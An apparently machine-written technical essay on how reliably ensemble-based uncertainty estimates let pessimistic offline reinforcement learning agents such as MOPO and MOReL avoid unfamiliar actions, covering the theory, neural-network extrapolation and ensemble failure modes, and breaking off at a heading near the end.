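# How reliable are the uncertainty estimates that pessimistic agents use to avoid unfamiliar actions?

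## How uncertainty penalties work and what they require

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a program, the agent, to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible over time. Some agents are pessimistic, which means they rank actions by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted outcome. Neural networks predict how well each action will turn out, and a separate calculation estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The amount subtracted is the uncertainty penalty, and it can make an action with a high but uncertain prediction rank below one with a lower but more certain prediction.

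Much of the current work on such penalties goes back to two 2020 methods, MOPO and MOReL, designed for agents that must learn from old records and cannot experiment. An agent cannot learn directly to avoid a disaster that is missing from the records, but it might still avoid it by keeping away from whatever its networks cannot predict. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is large wherever the network is badly wrong, and ordinary neural network training does not ensure that.

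### Learning from a fixed dataset

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action a (the forces its motors apply). It receives a reward r(s,a), a number the designer defines, and moves to a next state. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of the possible next states. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ a little below 1. A value function, or Q-function, is a network that estimates the return from taking action a in state s.

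In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts its policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of steps recorded while another decision-maker (the behavior policy) was acting, and the new policy is not used in the real environment until training is over. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as an example. Hospitals have long records of what physicians did and how patients fared, but nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients.

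The new policy can only improve on the recorded behavior by acting differently. The networks therefore have to predict what would happen for states and actions unlike those in the training data, which researchers call out of distribution. Most machine learning tools rely on new cases resembling the training data, and this use deliberately breaks that assumption.

Offline methods are either model-free or model-based. Model-free methods train a Q-function directly on the records. Model-based methods first train a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and then train the policy on sequences of steps simulated by that model.

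### Why a maximizing policy finds the errors

Any network trained on finite data makes errors, some too high and some too low. On their own, these might roughly cancel, but the policy is found by searching for the highest predictions, which favors the errors that are too high.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) isolates the effect in a setting with a single decision and no states. Each action has a true mean reward, and each trial adds noise with variance 1. The estimate for an action is the average over its N recorded trials, which is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 1/√N. Suppose the dataset holds 100 trials of each of 100 actions whose true mean is 0, and a single trial of one more action whose true mean is −0.5. The best of the 100 well-tried averages will be near 0.25. Because the estimate for the bad action rests on one trial, it is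 noisy enough to exceed 0.25 more than a fifth of the time. An agent that picks the highest estimate will therefore choose the bad action more than a fifth of the time, while an agent choosing at random would pick it about once in a hundred.

Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation: the same data determine both the estimation errors and the policy, so the policy picks actions whose values are overestimated. In problems with many steps, training sets an action's value partly from the predicted value of the policy's next action, so one overestimate raises the estimates for the actions that lead to it. An agent that can act would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with a standard model-free algorithm on a simulated running robot, in which the true return first rises with training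 and then collapses. More data did not generally prevent the collapse, so they distinguish it from ordinary overfitting.

Learned dynamics models have the same weakness, called model exploitation. A policy trained in the model drifts toward states where the model wrongly predicts high returns, and then performs much worse in the real environment than in the model.

### Subtracting, stopping, and taking a lower value

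An uncertainty penalty tries to make the overrated actions unattractive again. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO* (the name stands for model-based offline policy optimization), do it by changing the reward inside the learned model:

penalized reward = r(s,a) − λ·u(s,a)

Here u(s,a) estimates how wrong the dynamics model may be at that state and action, and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of uncertainty. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the penalized reward. Because the penalty applies at every step, a long stretch of uncertain states and actions reduces the total reward more than a short one.

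*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) stops the agent instead. It trains an ensemble of networks (four in the experiments) on the same task, with different starting weights and a different data order for each. For any state and action, the discrepancy is the largest distance between the next states that any two members predict. If it exceeds a threshold, the imagined sequence jumps to an artificial state named HALT, which the agent can never leave and where the reward is −κ at every step. In the main theorem, κ is the largest reward magnitude the environment allows, so HALT is as bad as the worst future the agent could have.

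The two designs fail differently. Yu and colleagues point out that a subtracted penalty lets the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, whereas a hard cutoff would end the sequence. However, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite uncertainty. Predicted reward cannot override MOReL's cutoff, but an action just under the threshold receives no penalty.

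Later work combines or changes these elements. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a framework that can combine MOPO's penalty with MOReL's early termination. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a terminal state with reward 0, whereas MOReL's has a negative reward. A terminal state with zero reward deters an agent only if continuing would have earned more than zero.

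Model-free methods have no dynamics model to be uncertain about, so they apply the penalty to the value. The usual form is a lower confidence bound, the mean of several value estimates minus a multiple β of their spread:

Q_LB(s,a) = mean − β·spread

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its uncertainty estimate from only two Q-functions, because existing algorithms already train two. A related method takes the minimum over an ensemble of Q-functions, which *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a proxy for a lower confidence bound. With two Q-functions, the two methods can give the same result, because the mean of two numbers minus their standard deviation (half the gap between them) is the smaller number.

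### The guarantee and its condition

Theorems support this kind of pessimism, and Yu and colleagues derive theirs from an exact identity. For any policy, the return in the learned model minus the return in reality equals γ, the discount factor, times the discounted sum of G(s,a) over the states and actions that the policy visits in the learned model. G(s,a) is the average true value of the next state that the model predicts, minus the average true value of the next state that would really follow. If a model error does not change the average value of the next state, G is zero and the error is harmless.

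G can't be computed because it depends on the true value function, but it can be bounded. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no value exceeds r_max/(1−γ) in size, so G is at most r_max/(1−γ) times the total variation distance (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the predicted and real next-state distributions. Yu and colleagues call u an admissible error estimator if u(s,a) is at least this distance at every state and action. If u is admissible and λ is γ·r_max/(1−γ), the penalized return in the learned model is a lower bound on the true return for every policy.

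The proof requires less than the full assumption when it is applied to a single policy: λ·u(s,a) only has to cover the effect of model error at the states and actions that policy visits in the learned model. But training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest penalized return, so the bound has to hold wherever the search might go, which in practice means everywhere.

A lower bound alone isn't enough, because an enormous constant u would satisfy the condition while giving the agent no information. A further theorem makes the method useful by guaranteeing that the trained policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the other policy's accumulated uncertainty in the model. For example, the model learned from the behavior policy's steps, so u should be small along that policy's path, and the trained policy should then do about as well as the behavior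 policy or better. Hence u has to be large enough everywhere to satisfy the condition, but small on good, familiar paths.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theory gives a penalty weight λ of 99. An error estimate of 0.02 then lowers the agent's reward by nearly 2 per step, almost twice the most it could earn. The NeurIPS meta-review of *MOPO* (2020), which summarizes the referees' opinions, lists the looseness of the bound among the paper's limitations.

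Kidambi and colleagues prove something similar for MOReL. Their ideal detector marks a state and action as known only if the model's error there, in total variation distance, is guaranteed to be at most some α. The value of any policy in the pessimistic model then exceeds its true value by at most 2γ·R_max·α/(1−γ)², plus a term for errors about the starting state. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the first term is 19,800·α, while returns can range only from −100 to 100. So α would have to be below about 0.01 for that term to be smaller than the full range of returns. I would read such theorems as showing that lower model error tightens the bound, and would not use them to certify a particular system.

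Jin and colleagues state precisely what the penalty must satisfy. Their algorithm handles episodes of H steps and works backward from the last step. At step h it estimates, from the dataset, the reward plus the value of what comes next, and subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s,a). The penalty is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1−ξ over the random collection of the data, the error of that estimate is at most Γ_h(s,a) for all states, actions and steps at once. When this holds, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. This bound doesn't depend on how poorly the data cover the bad actions, so the single trial of the bad action in the bandit example above would do no harm.

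They also construct such a quantifier, and prove that it works, for environments whose rewards and dynamics are linear in a known list of features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to β/√(N+1), which shrinks as N, the number of times the pair occurs in the data, grows. The proof requires that the algorithm be given the right features beforehand. A neural network learns its own features during training, and no comparable proof establishes how large its penalty should be far from the data.

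### What practical methods compute instead

An admissible error estimator bounds the distance between the learned dynamics and the real ones, but measuring that distance requires the real dynamics. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) describe the result as a breakdown between theory and practice, because the programs compute a heuristic instead of the distance used in the proofs. They list six heuristics that researchers have used or could use, all calculated from the outputs of an ensemble.

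An agent that should avoid unfamiliar actions needs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. This is uncertainty that comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which no amount of data removes. Someone who has watched a roulette wheel for a year has hardly any epistemic uncertainty about it, but the result of each spin is still random. If a sealed box always does the same thing when opened, but nobody has opened it, the uncertainty about what it does is all epistemic.

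MOPO's estimate does not obviously supply it. Each member of its ensemble outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation, over the next state and reward, and u(s,a) is the largest of the predicted standard deviations. Yu and colleagues wanted to capture both kinds of uncertainty, and they say their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" but performs well enough in their experiments. Lu and colleagues class it as purely aleatoric because it does not depend on whether the members' means differ. MOReL's discrepancy measures only how far the members' predictions differ from one another. Researchers call this spread disagreement, and it is the standard proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

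Two small cases show how far apart the formulas can be. Let an ensemble have two members that forecast one number.

| Forecasts | MOPO's estimate | MOReL's discrepancy | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means 1 and 3, each with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.12 |
| Means 2 and 2, each with standard deviation 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last column is the ensemble standard deviation, which Lu and colleagues add to the comparison. It is the square root of the sum of the members' average predicted variance and the variance of their means, so it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. The upper row looks like an unfamiliar action and the lower row like a familiar but noisy one, yet MOPO's formula penalizes the noisy one four times as heavily.

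Researchers have not fully agreed on what the penalty measures. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that earlier papers interpret it as aleatoric, as epistemic, or as both, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* says that ensembles often conflate the two. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still uses the largest standard deviation in the ensemble as its uncertainty estimate, and acknowledges that predicted return and uncertainty may not match the true dynamics out of distribution.

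Without the bound, theory no longer determines λ, so the user has to tune it. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ where u understates the true error and a smaller one where u overstates it, but following this advice requires knowing the true error. Tuning also requires a measure of success, and the most trustworthy one comes from running the policy in the real environment, which the offline setting was meant to avoid. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which considers MOPO for choosing drug doses, notes that well-calibrated estimates and a properly tuned λ should in theory yield only safe improvements, yet MOPO often fails to match expert behavior even when the dataset contains it. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make policies perform worse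 and generalize poorly.

### Ranking, scale and coverage

An uncertainty estimate can be good in one respect and poor in another, and experiments often test only one of them.

Uncertainty estimates rank errors well when larger errors get larger estimates. Lu and colleagues measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true errors. It ignores their size, so estimates that rank errors perfectly can still be a thousand times too small.

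Uncertainty estimates have the right scale if they are as large as the errors. If every estimate is too small by the same factor, a larger penalty weight λ fully corrects this. If the estimates are too small by a factor of 2 near the data and 50 far from it, no single λ is right in both places, and the user must either penalize familiar actions too much or unfamiliar ones too little.

Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. For a Gaussian forecast, the interval of one standard deviation either side of the mean should contain about 68% of outcomes. If it contains 40%, the forecasts are overconfident. Coverage is an average over a set of test cases, so good coverage is a much weaker condition than that of Jin and colleagues, which requires the errors at all states and actions to lie within their bounds simultaneously. If 95% intervals have the correct coverage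 on 1,000 candidate actions, about 50 true outcomes still fall outside them, some far below the forecast. An agent that searches for the best-looking action doesn't choose among the 1,000 at random, so the chance that its chosen action's outcome falls outside the interval may be higher than 5%.

Levine and colleagues explain why accurate uncertainty estimates matter more in offline learning than in the older use of uncertainty for exploration, where an agent seeks out uncertain actions to learn from them. An exploring agent with a poor estimate wastes some trials but discovers the error. Offline, the estimate has to directly measure how far the agent can trust a value, which they consider a much stricter requirement. They also suggest that excessive pessimism may be one of the larger obstacles to better performance on current benchmarks.

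### Three actions

A one-step example shows what tuning can and cannot do. Action A is familiar, its predicted and true rewards are both 1.0, and the ensemble's spread is 0.05. Actions B and C are unfamiliar, and each has a predicted reward of 3.0 but a true reward of −10. They differ only in the spread, which is 0.3 for B and 0.05 for C.

Without a penalty the agent takes B or C. It prefers A to B when 1.0 − 0.05λ is greater than 3.0 − 0.3λ, that is, when λ exceeds 8. In general, λ has to exceed the gap in predicted reward divided by the gap in spread, so the required λ rises quickly as the spreads get closer. If B's spread were 0.1, λ would have to exceed 40, and if it were 0.06, λ would have to exceed 200.

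A and C have the same spread, so both actions lose 0.05λ. C stays 2 points ahead, and no value of λ makes the agent prefer A to C.

| Action | Predicted reward | Spread | True reward | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 44 | Score at λ = 260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.2 | −12 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.3 | −10 | 0.0 | −10.2 | −75 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.05 | −10 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −10 |

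At λ = 10 the agent correctly avoids B, even though the theory's condition fails. B's score of 0 is well above its true value of −10, so it is not a lower bound, but it is below A's score, and only the order matters for this choice. B's score becomes a true lower bound only when λ reaches about 44. A heuristic penalty can therefore work well in practice at a scale far below the one the guarantee requires, which is probably part of why penalties perform respectably on benchmarks.

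In the λ = 260 column, every score is at or below the true reward, so the guarantee's condition holds for all three actions, yet the agent still takes C. This is consistent with the result of Jin and colleagues, which allows the agent to fall short of the best action by up to twice that action's penalty, here 2 × 13 = 26, and the agent falls short by 11. To steer the agent to A, an estimator would have to give C a large penalty and A a small one, but an estimate of 0.05 for both gives them the same penalty at any multiplier.

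The scores in the table would be the same even if C's true reward were −10,000, because the agent calculates them from only the prediction and the spread. An error of any size goes unpenalized if the ensemble's members agree on the same wrong forecast, as networks with the same design and training data sometimes do.

MOReL's cutoff does no better on these numbers. If the threshold is between 0.05 and 0.3, B leads to HALT, A and C pass, and the agent takes C. If the threshold is below 0.05, A also leads to HALT, and the agent has no acceptable action left.

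## What neural networks predict far from their training data

A penalty protects an agent from an unfamiliar action only if the networks' predictions for that action have a large spread. The training data do not determine whether they will. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that, for any finite range of training inputs, infinitely many functions fit the data to any chosen precision but differ arbitrarily outside that range. A network's output outside the range depends on its architecture and training procedure, and so does the disagreement among the members of an ensemble. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Disagreement flags an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to give different predictions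 for it.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. With the ReLU activation, a unit is off and outputs zero when that result is negative, and is on and outputs the result unchanged when it is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network computes a single linear function, f(x) = Vx + a. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, and there are finitely many of these regions because the network has finitely many units.

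As α grows, the points αx move outward from the origin along a straight path through the input x. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it, so the path can't leave a region and return. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this as a lemma. From that point on, the output is α·Vx + a, a straight line in α.

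The lemma does not give the distance at which this happens. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained ReLU networks outside the training range, and the R² was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. For two-layer networks in an idealized, infinitely wide setting, they prove that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance.

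Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the true function is linear, and Xu and colleagues show that ReLU networks can then extrapolate well, provided the training data cover every direction. Errors were much larger when one input was constant in the data or when some inputs had only one sign. Recorded experience from a single behavior policy often has such gaps, because a competent operator avoids whole classes of states and actions.

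### Why a classifier's confidence approaches 1

A classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^score. Suppose that, far from the training data, one of two classes has a lead in score that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. After ten units the lead is 5 and the classifier's confidence is 99.3%. After twenty units its confidence is 99.995%, although the input is even less like the training data.

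Hein and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. For almost any input x and any ε > 0, some multiple of x receives a confidence of at least 1 − ε for one class, and the confidence tends to 1 as the multiple grows. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU-type activations, and has two conditions:

- No region's matrix V has two identical rows, which would mean that two classes' scores change at exactly the same rate in every direction. The authors consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.
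- The inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Nor does it directly apply to an action whose motor forces have a maximum.

Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to make classifiers less confident, only makes overconfidence begin further from the training data. A different architecture, the radial basis function network, provably gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data, because its units respond to the distance from stored training points.

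Averaging several networks does not make uncertainty depend on distance from the training data. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) analyzes ensembles of ReLU classifiers, as well as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. If no entry of any member's outer matrix V is zero, four common uncertainty scores, including the variance between members, approach fixed values as one input coordinate grows without limit. These values can still be high, for instance when members settle on different classes. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, uncertainty was constant over large open areas far from the data, though this effect was weaker in an ensemble whose training encouraged the members to differ.

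### A Gaussian over the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, offer a cheap remedy. The last layer of a two-class network multiplies a vector of features φ, computed by the earlier layers, by a vector of weights. Ordinary training finds one weight vector. They replace it with a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and average the prediction over that distribution. The confidence is then approximately the logistic function of the absolute value of

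z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8)·φᵀΣφ)

When Σ = 0, the denominator is 1 and z grows with distance as before. Otherwise, the numerator and denominator both eventually grow in proportion to distance, so z approaches a constant and the confidence approaches a limit below 1.

That limit may still be high. With a single feature and a mean weight of 2, it is about 96% when the weight's standard deviation is 1 and about 69% when the standard deviation is 4.

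Experiments on two-class versions of four image datasets tested networks on images of random noise scaled up by a factor of 100. Standard networks were 98.8% to 100% confident about these images on average, and the last-layer method reduced this to between 51% and 68%. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 99.9% to 79.4% on handwritten digits. The width of the Gaussian had been tuned partly on noise images, so noise was a favorable test.

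The theorem covers only two classes. In tests with ten classes, on noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, the method gave an average confidence of 17.4% for a classifier of object photographs but 99.9% for a digit classifier. Using a Gaussian over the weights of all layers reduced the latter to 55.6%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) attributes the remaining overconfidence to the output's variance growing with the square of distance from the data, which means its standard deviation grows only linearly, no faster than the mean. The paper's extension makes the variance grow with the cube of distance, so the class probabilities become equal in the limit. Neither theorem guarantees high uncertainty for an input only slightly outside the data.

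### How far apart regressors can drift

Dynamics models and value functions predict quantities, so they have no softmax to push confidence toward 1. The reliability of their uncertainty estimates depends on how the disagreement among ensemble members compares with the prediction error.

Take two ReLU regressors and follow one ray until both have entered their final regions. Their predictions are m₁α + c₁ and m₂α + c₂, so

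|difference| ≤ |m₁ − m₂|·α + |c₁ − c₂|

Likewise, the standard deviation of any number of members is at most α times the standard deviation of their slopes plus the standard deviation of their constants. Disagreement can therefore grow at most linearly with distance, but nothing limits how fast the true function departs from the predictions.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ReLU network trained on x² for x from −3 to 3, which continues past 3 at a slope of about 6. To extend the example to an ensemble, suppose two such networks both pass through the correct value of 9 at x = 3 and continue with slopes of 5.8 and 6.2. At a distance d past the data, their average prediction is off by d², while each network's prediction differs from that average by 0.2d.

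| Distance past the data | True value | Ensemble mean | Error | Spread | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.61 | 9.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0.6 | 15 |
| 10 | 169 | 69 | 100 | 2 | 50 |

The spread ranks these inputs correctly by error, but it underestimates the error by a factor that grows with distance. With a penalty weight λ of 10, the penalty covers the error up to a distance of 2, but every finite λ fails at some distance. The predictions here are too low, which is harmless to a pessimistic agent. If the true function bent downward by the same amount, the errors would be just as large, but the predictions would be too high.

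The agent chooses by the penalized score, which here is also a straight line, 9 + (6 − 0.2λ)·d. If λ is below 30, the score keeps rising with distance, and the agent prefers the most extreme input it can reach. If λ is above 30, the score falls beyond the edge of the data, so the agent stays within the data, even though the penalty is far too small to cover the error at great distances.

In experiments, ensemble disagreement has been much smaller than the ensemble's error. Rocha and colleagues trained six networks on the function sin(x² + y²) using points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, then tested them between 2.2 and 4 units. The true function stays between −1 and 1, but the ensemble's error was above 4, and its disagreement was about 0.23 of the error. On an inverse-square function, the ratio was 0.09. To match the error, λ, the multiplier on disagreement, would have had to be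 roughly 4 for the first function and 11 for the second.

Because the spread grows linearly, it also starts near zero at the edge of the data. Suppose a robot loses its balance half a unit past the edge and the true reward drops to −100. The spread in the two-member example is only 0.1 at that point. A MOReL-style cutoff that triggers when two members differ by more than 0.5 would accept every input up to a distance of 1.25, including the one where the robot loses its balance. It would reject an input at a distance of 10, but the policy may reach the nearer one first.

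*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) tested uncertainty estimates for neural networks that approximate turbulence in fluid simulations. An ensemble of networks was overconfident at the border of the training data. The largest error was not at the point furthest from the data, and the ensemble handled this better than the other methods, whose uncertainty depended simply on distance.

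### When predictions level off

Sigmoid and tanh units, by contrast, saturate, so their output hardly changes far from the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on the same x² data, and its output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If each member of an ensemble levels off at its own value, the spread of their predictions settles at the standard deviation of those values, while the error can keep growing.

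The linear argument also applies at large distances to networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network generally does not level off on either side, because fitting x² takes units facing both ways. Their network rose on both sides, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

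*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested tanh networks that predict the energy of carbon atoms from their arrangement. The study built ensembles of 100 models in four ways: by resampling the data, by dropout, by varying the starting weights, and by saving one network at different stages of training. Outside the training data, the uncertainty often leveled off or even fell as the errors grew, so it could rank worse predictions as more reliable.

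Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, has a similar effect on ReLU networks. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that for infinitely wide networks a single such layer keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded at any distance from the training data. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In small experiments, the normalized networks leveled off soon after the edge of the data. A pessimistic agent then has one less reason to choose unfamiliar actions, because predicted rewards can't grow without limit, but the ensemble members' disagreement can't grow much either.

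Some evidence also suggests that networks with many inputs make more cautious predictions on unfamiliar data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. Predictions tended toward a constant close to the best single answer for the whole training set. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing smaller values in the later layers, so that the network's constant terms dominate the output. The exceptions they found included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two patterns by limiting their claim to regressors with unbounded outputs and no normalization.

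Whether this constant prediction is cautious depends on the training data. One of Kang and colleagues' tasks gave a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class earns −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on average rewards abstains, which earns 0. A competent operator's records have a high average reward, so a reward model trained on them would predict a high reward even for an unfamiliar, disastrous action. Ensemble members trained on the same records would fall back on the same average, so their disagreement would shrink.

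### Feature collapse

Uncertainty estimates can fail even on unfamiliar inputs that are not far from the training data. If a network's earlier layers map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, everything computed from those features is the same for both inputs, including the prediction, the predicted noise and the uncertainty from a last-layer Gaussian. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem, known as feature collapse.

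Ordinary training does little to prevent a network from representing unfamiliar inputs the same way as familiar ones. Suppose a network learns to predict braking distances from speed and road surface, but every recorded road was dry. Features that ignore the surface fit these records as well as features that include it. A network with such features gives an icy road the same prediction, with the same uncertainty, as a dry road at the same speed.

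Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a stronger push toward collapse in deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the data, but here it measures that distance between features. Training squeezes the features together because part of the objective gets smaller as they line up. In a two-dimensional example, the network squashed the whole plane almost into a line, and a point from an empty area landed on top of one of the classes.

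They then measured whether two such models could tell photographs of objects (the training data) from pictures of house numbers. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Without a constraint that makes the features roughly preserve distances, one model scored 0.498 and the other 0.876. With the constraint, they scored 0.959 and 0.958. The first model's classification accuracy was 93.6% without the constraint and 95.7% with it, so accuracy barely reflected how poor the unconstrained version's uncertainty estimates were. The constrained and unconstrained versions used different network designs, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap.

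*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a check that compares how densely the training features fill the space around familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the two sets of densities do not overlap, the network has not collapsed those unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. The check needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, which an operator can't supply for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

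Ensembles have some protection, because each member learns its own features. If the road surface input was zero in every record, training never adjusts the weights attached to it, since each adjustment is proportional to the input. The weights keep their random starting values, so the members respond differently to ice. But many training setups include weight decay, which would shrink these weights toward zero, and the surface would then have no effect on any member's predictions.

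### A physics test with a known answer

*Deeply Uncertain* (Caldeira and Nord, 2020) compared three methods of estimating uncertainty in neural networks. The networks had to work out the gravitational acceleration g from a simulated pendulum's length, mass, swing angle and ten noisy measurements of its period. For small swings, the right answer is g = 4π²L/T², where L is the length and T the period. In the 90,000 training examples, g ranged from 5 to 15 m/s² and L from 0.2 to 0.8 m.

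The study tested an ensemble of ten ReLU networks, a Bayesian neural network (which learns a distribution over all its weights) and concrete dropout (a version of dropout that learns how often to switch units off). It measured epistemic uncertainty as the spread of ten predictions, and each network also estimated the noise.

For g above 15, all the networks predicted values near the top of the training range and never higher. The epistemic uncertainty of the ensemble and the Bayesian network rose slowly but severely understated the error. The inputs in this test need not look extreme, because the length and period can each be familiar even when their combination is new. For a pendulum half a meter long, doubling g from 15 to 30 shortens the period from about 1.15 to 0.81 seconds, a period that a shorter pendulum in the training data could easily have.

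In another test, the pendulum was longer but g stayed within the training range. The table shows the average miscalibration over six runs, which measures how far the coverage of the stated intervals is from the correct coverage. Perfect intervals score 0, and the worst possible score is 0.5.

| Method | Length 0.2–0.8 m (training range) | 0.8–1.2 m | 1.2–1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
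| Bayesian network | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.067 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Concrete dropout was the best method inside the training range and the worst outside it. It learned to switch off fewer than one unit in 10,000, so its ten predictions were nearly identical for most inputs. The ensemble did best outside the range, and the authors recommend it. Its intervals included the estimated measurement noise, which was substantial and probably helped cover moderate errors. At the longest lengths, all three methods understated their uncertainty. The authors conclude that ensembles and Bayesian networks might flag unfamiliar inputs, but that the size of their estimates of epistemic uncertainty for those inputs is unreliable.

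## When ensemble members agree on the same mistake

The ensemble did best outside the training range in the pendulum test, but no ensemble's disagreement can show an error that every member makes.

### Training a deep ensemble

Researchers call an ensemble of neural networks a deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that most later work follows. For a task that predicts a number, each network outputs two values, a mean μ and a variance σ². For a training example with true outcome y, the quantity that training minimizes is, up to a constant,

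½·log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The second term penalizes errors more when the predicted variance is small, and the first term penalizes large variances. The predicted variance therefore ends up near the typical squared error on the training data.

The recipe repeats this training five times by default, each time with new random starting weights and a new random order of examples. Every member trains on the whole dataset. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each member on its own random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, but this made the results worse. An optional step adds slightly altered examples, chosen to increase the network's error. This helped on some datasets.

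The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' means, and its variance is their average stated variance plus their disagreement.

Classifiers output probabilities, so they need a different formula. The usual one is mutual information, which is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities minus the average of their individual entropies. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If one member gives two classes probabilities of 90/10 and another gives 10/90, the average is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each member's entropy is 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If both members give 90/10, the mutual information is zero, even if both are wrong.

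Disagreement between ensemble members indicates epistemic uncertainty. Where data are plentiful, every member has to fit them, so the members make similar predictions. If two members differ at some input, the data did not determine the answer there. But a pessimistic agent needs the converse, that members differ wherever the data do not determine the answer, and this doesn't follow because five networks can all fill a gap in the data in the same way.

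### The benchmark record

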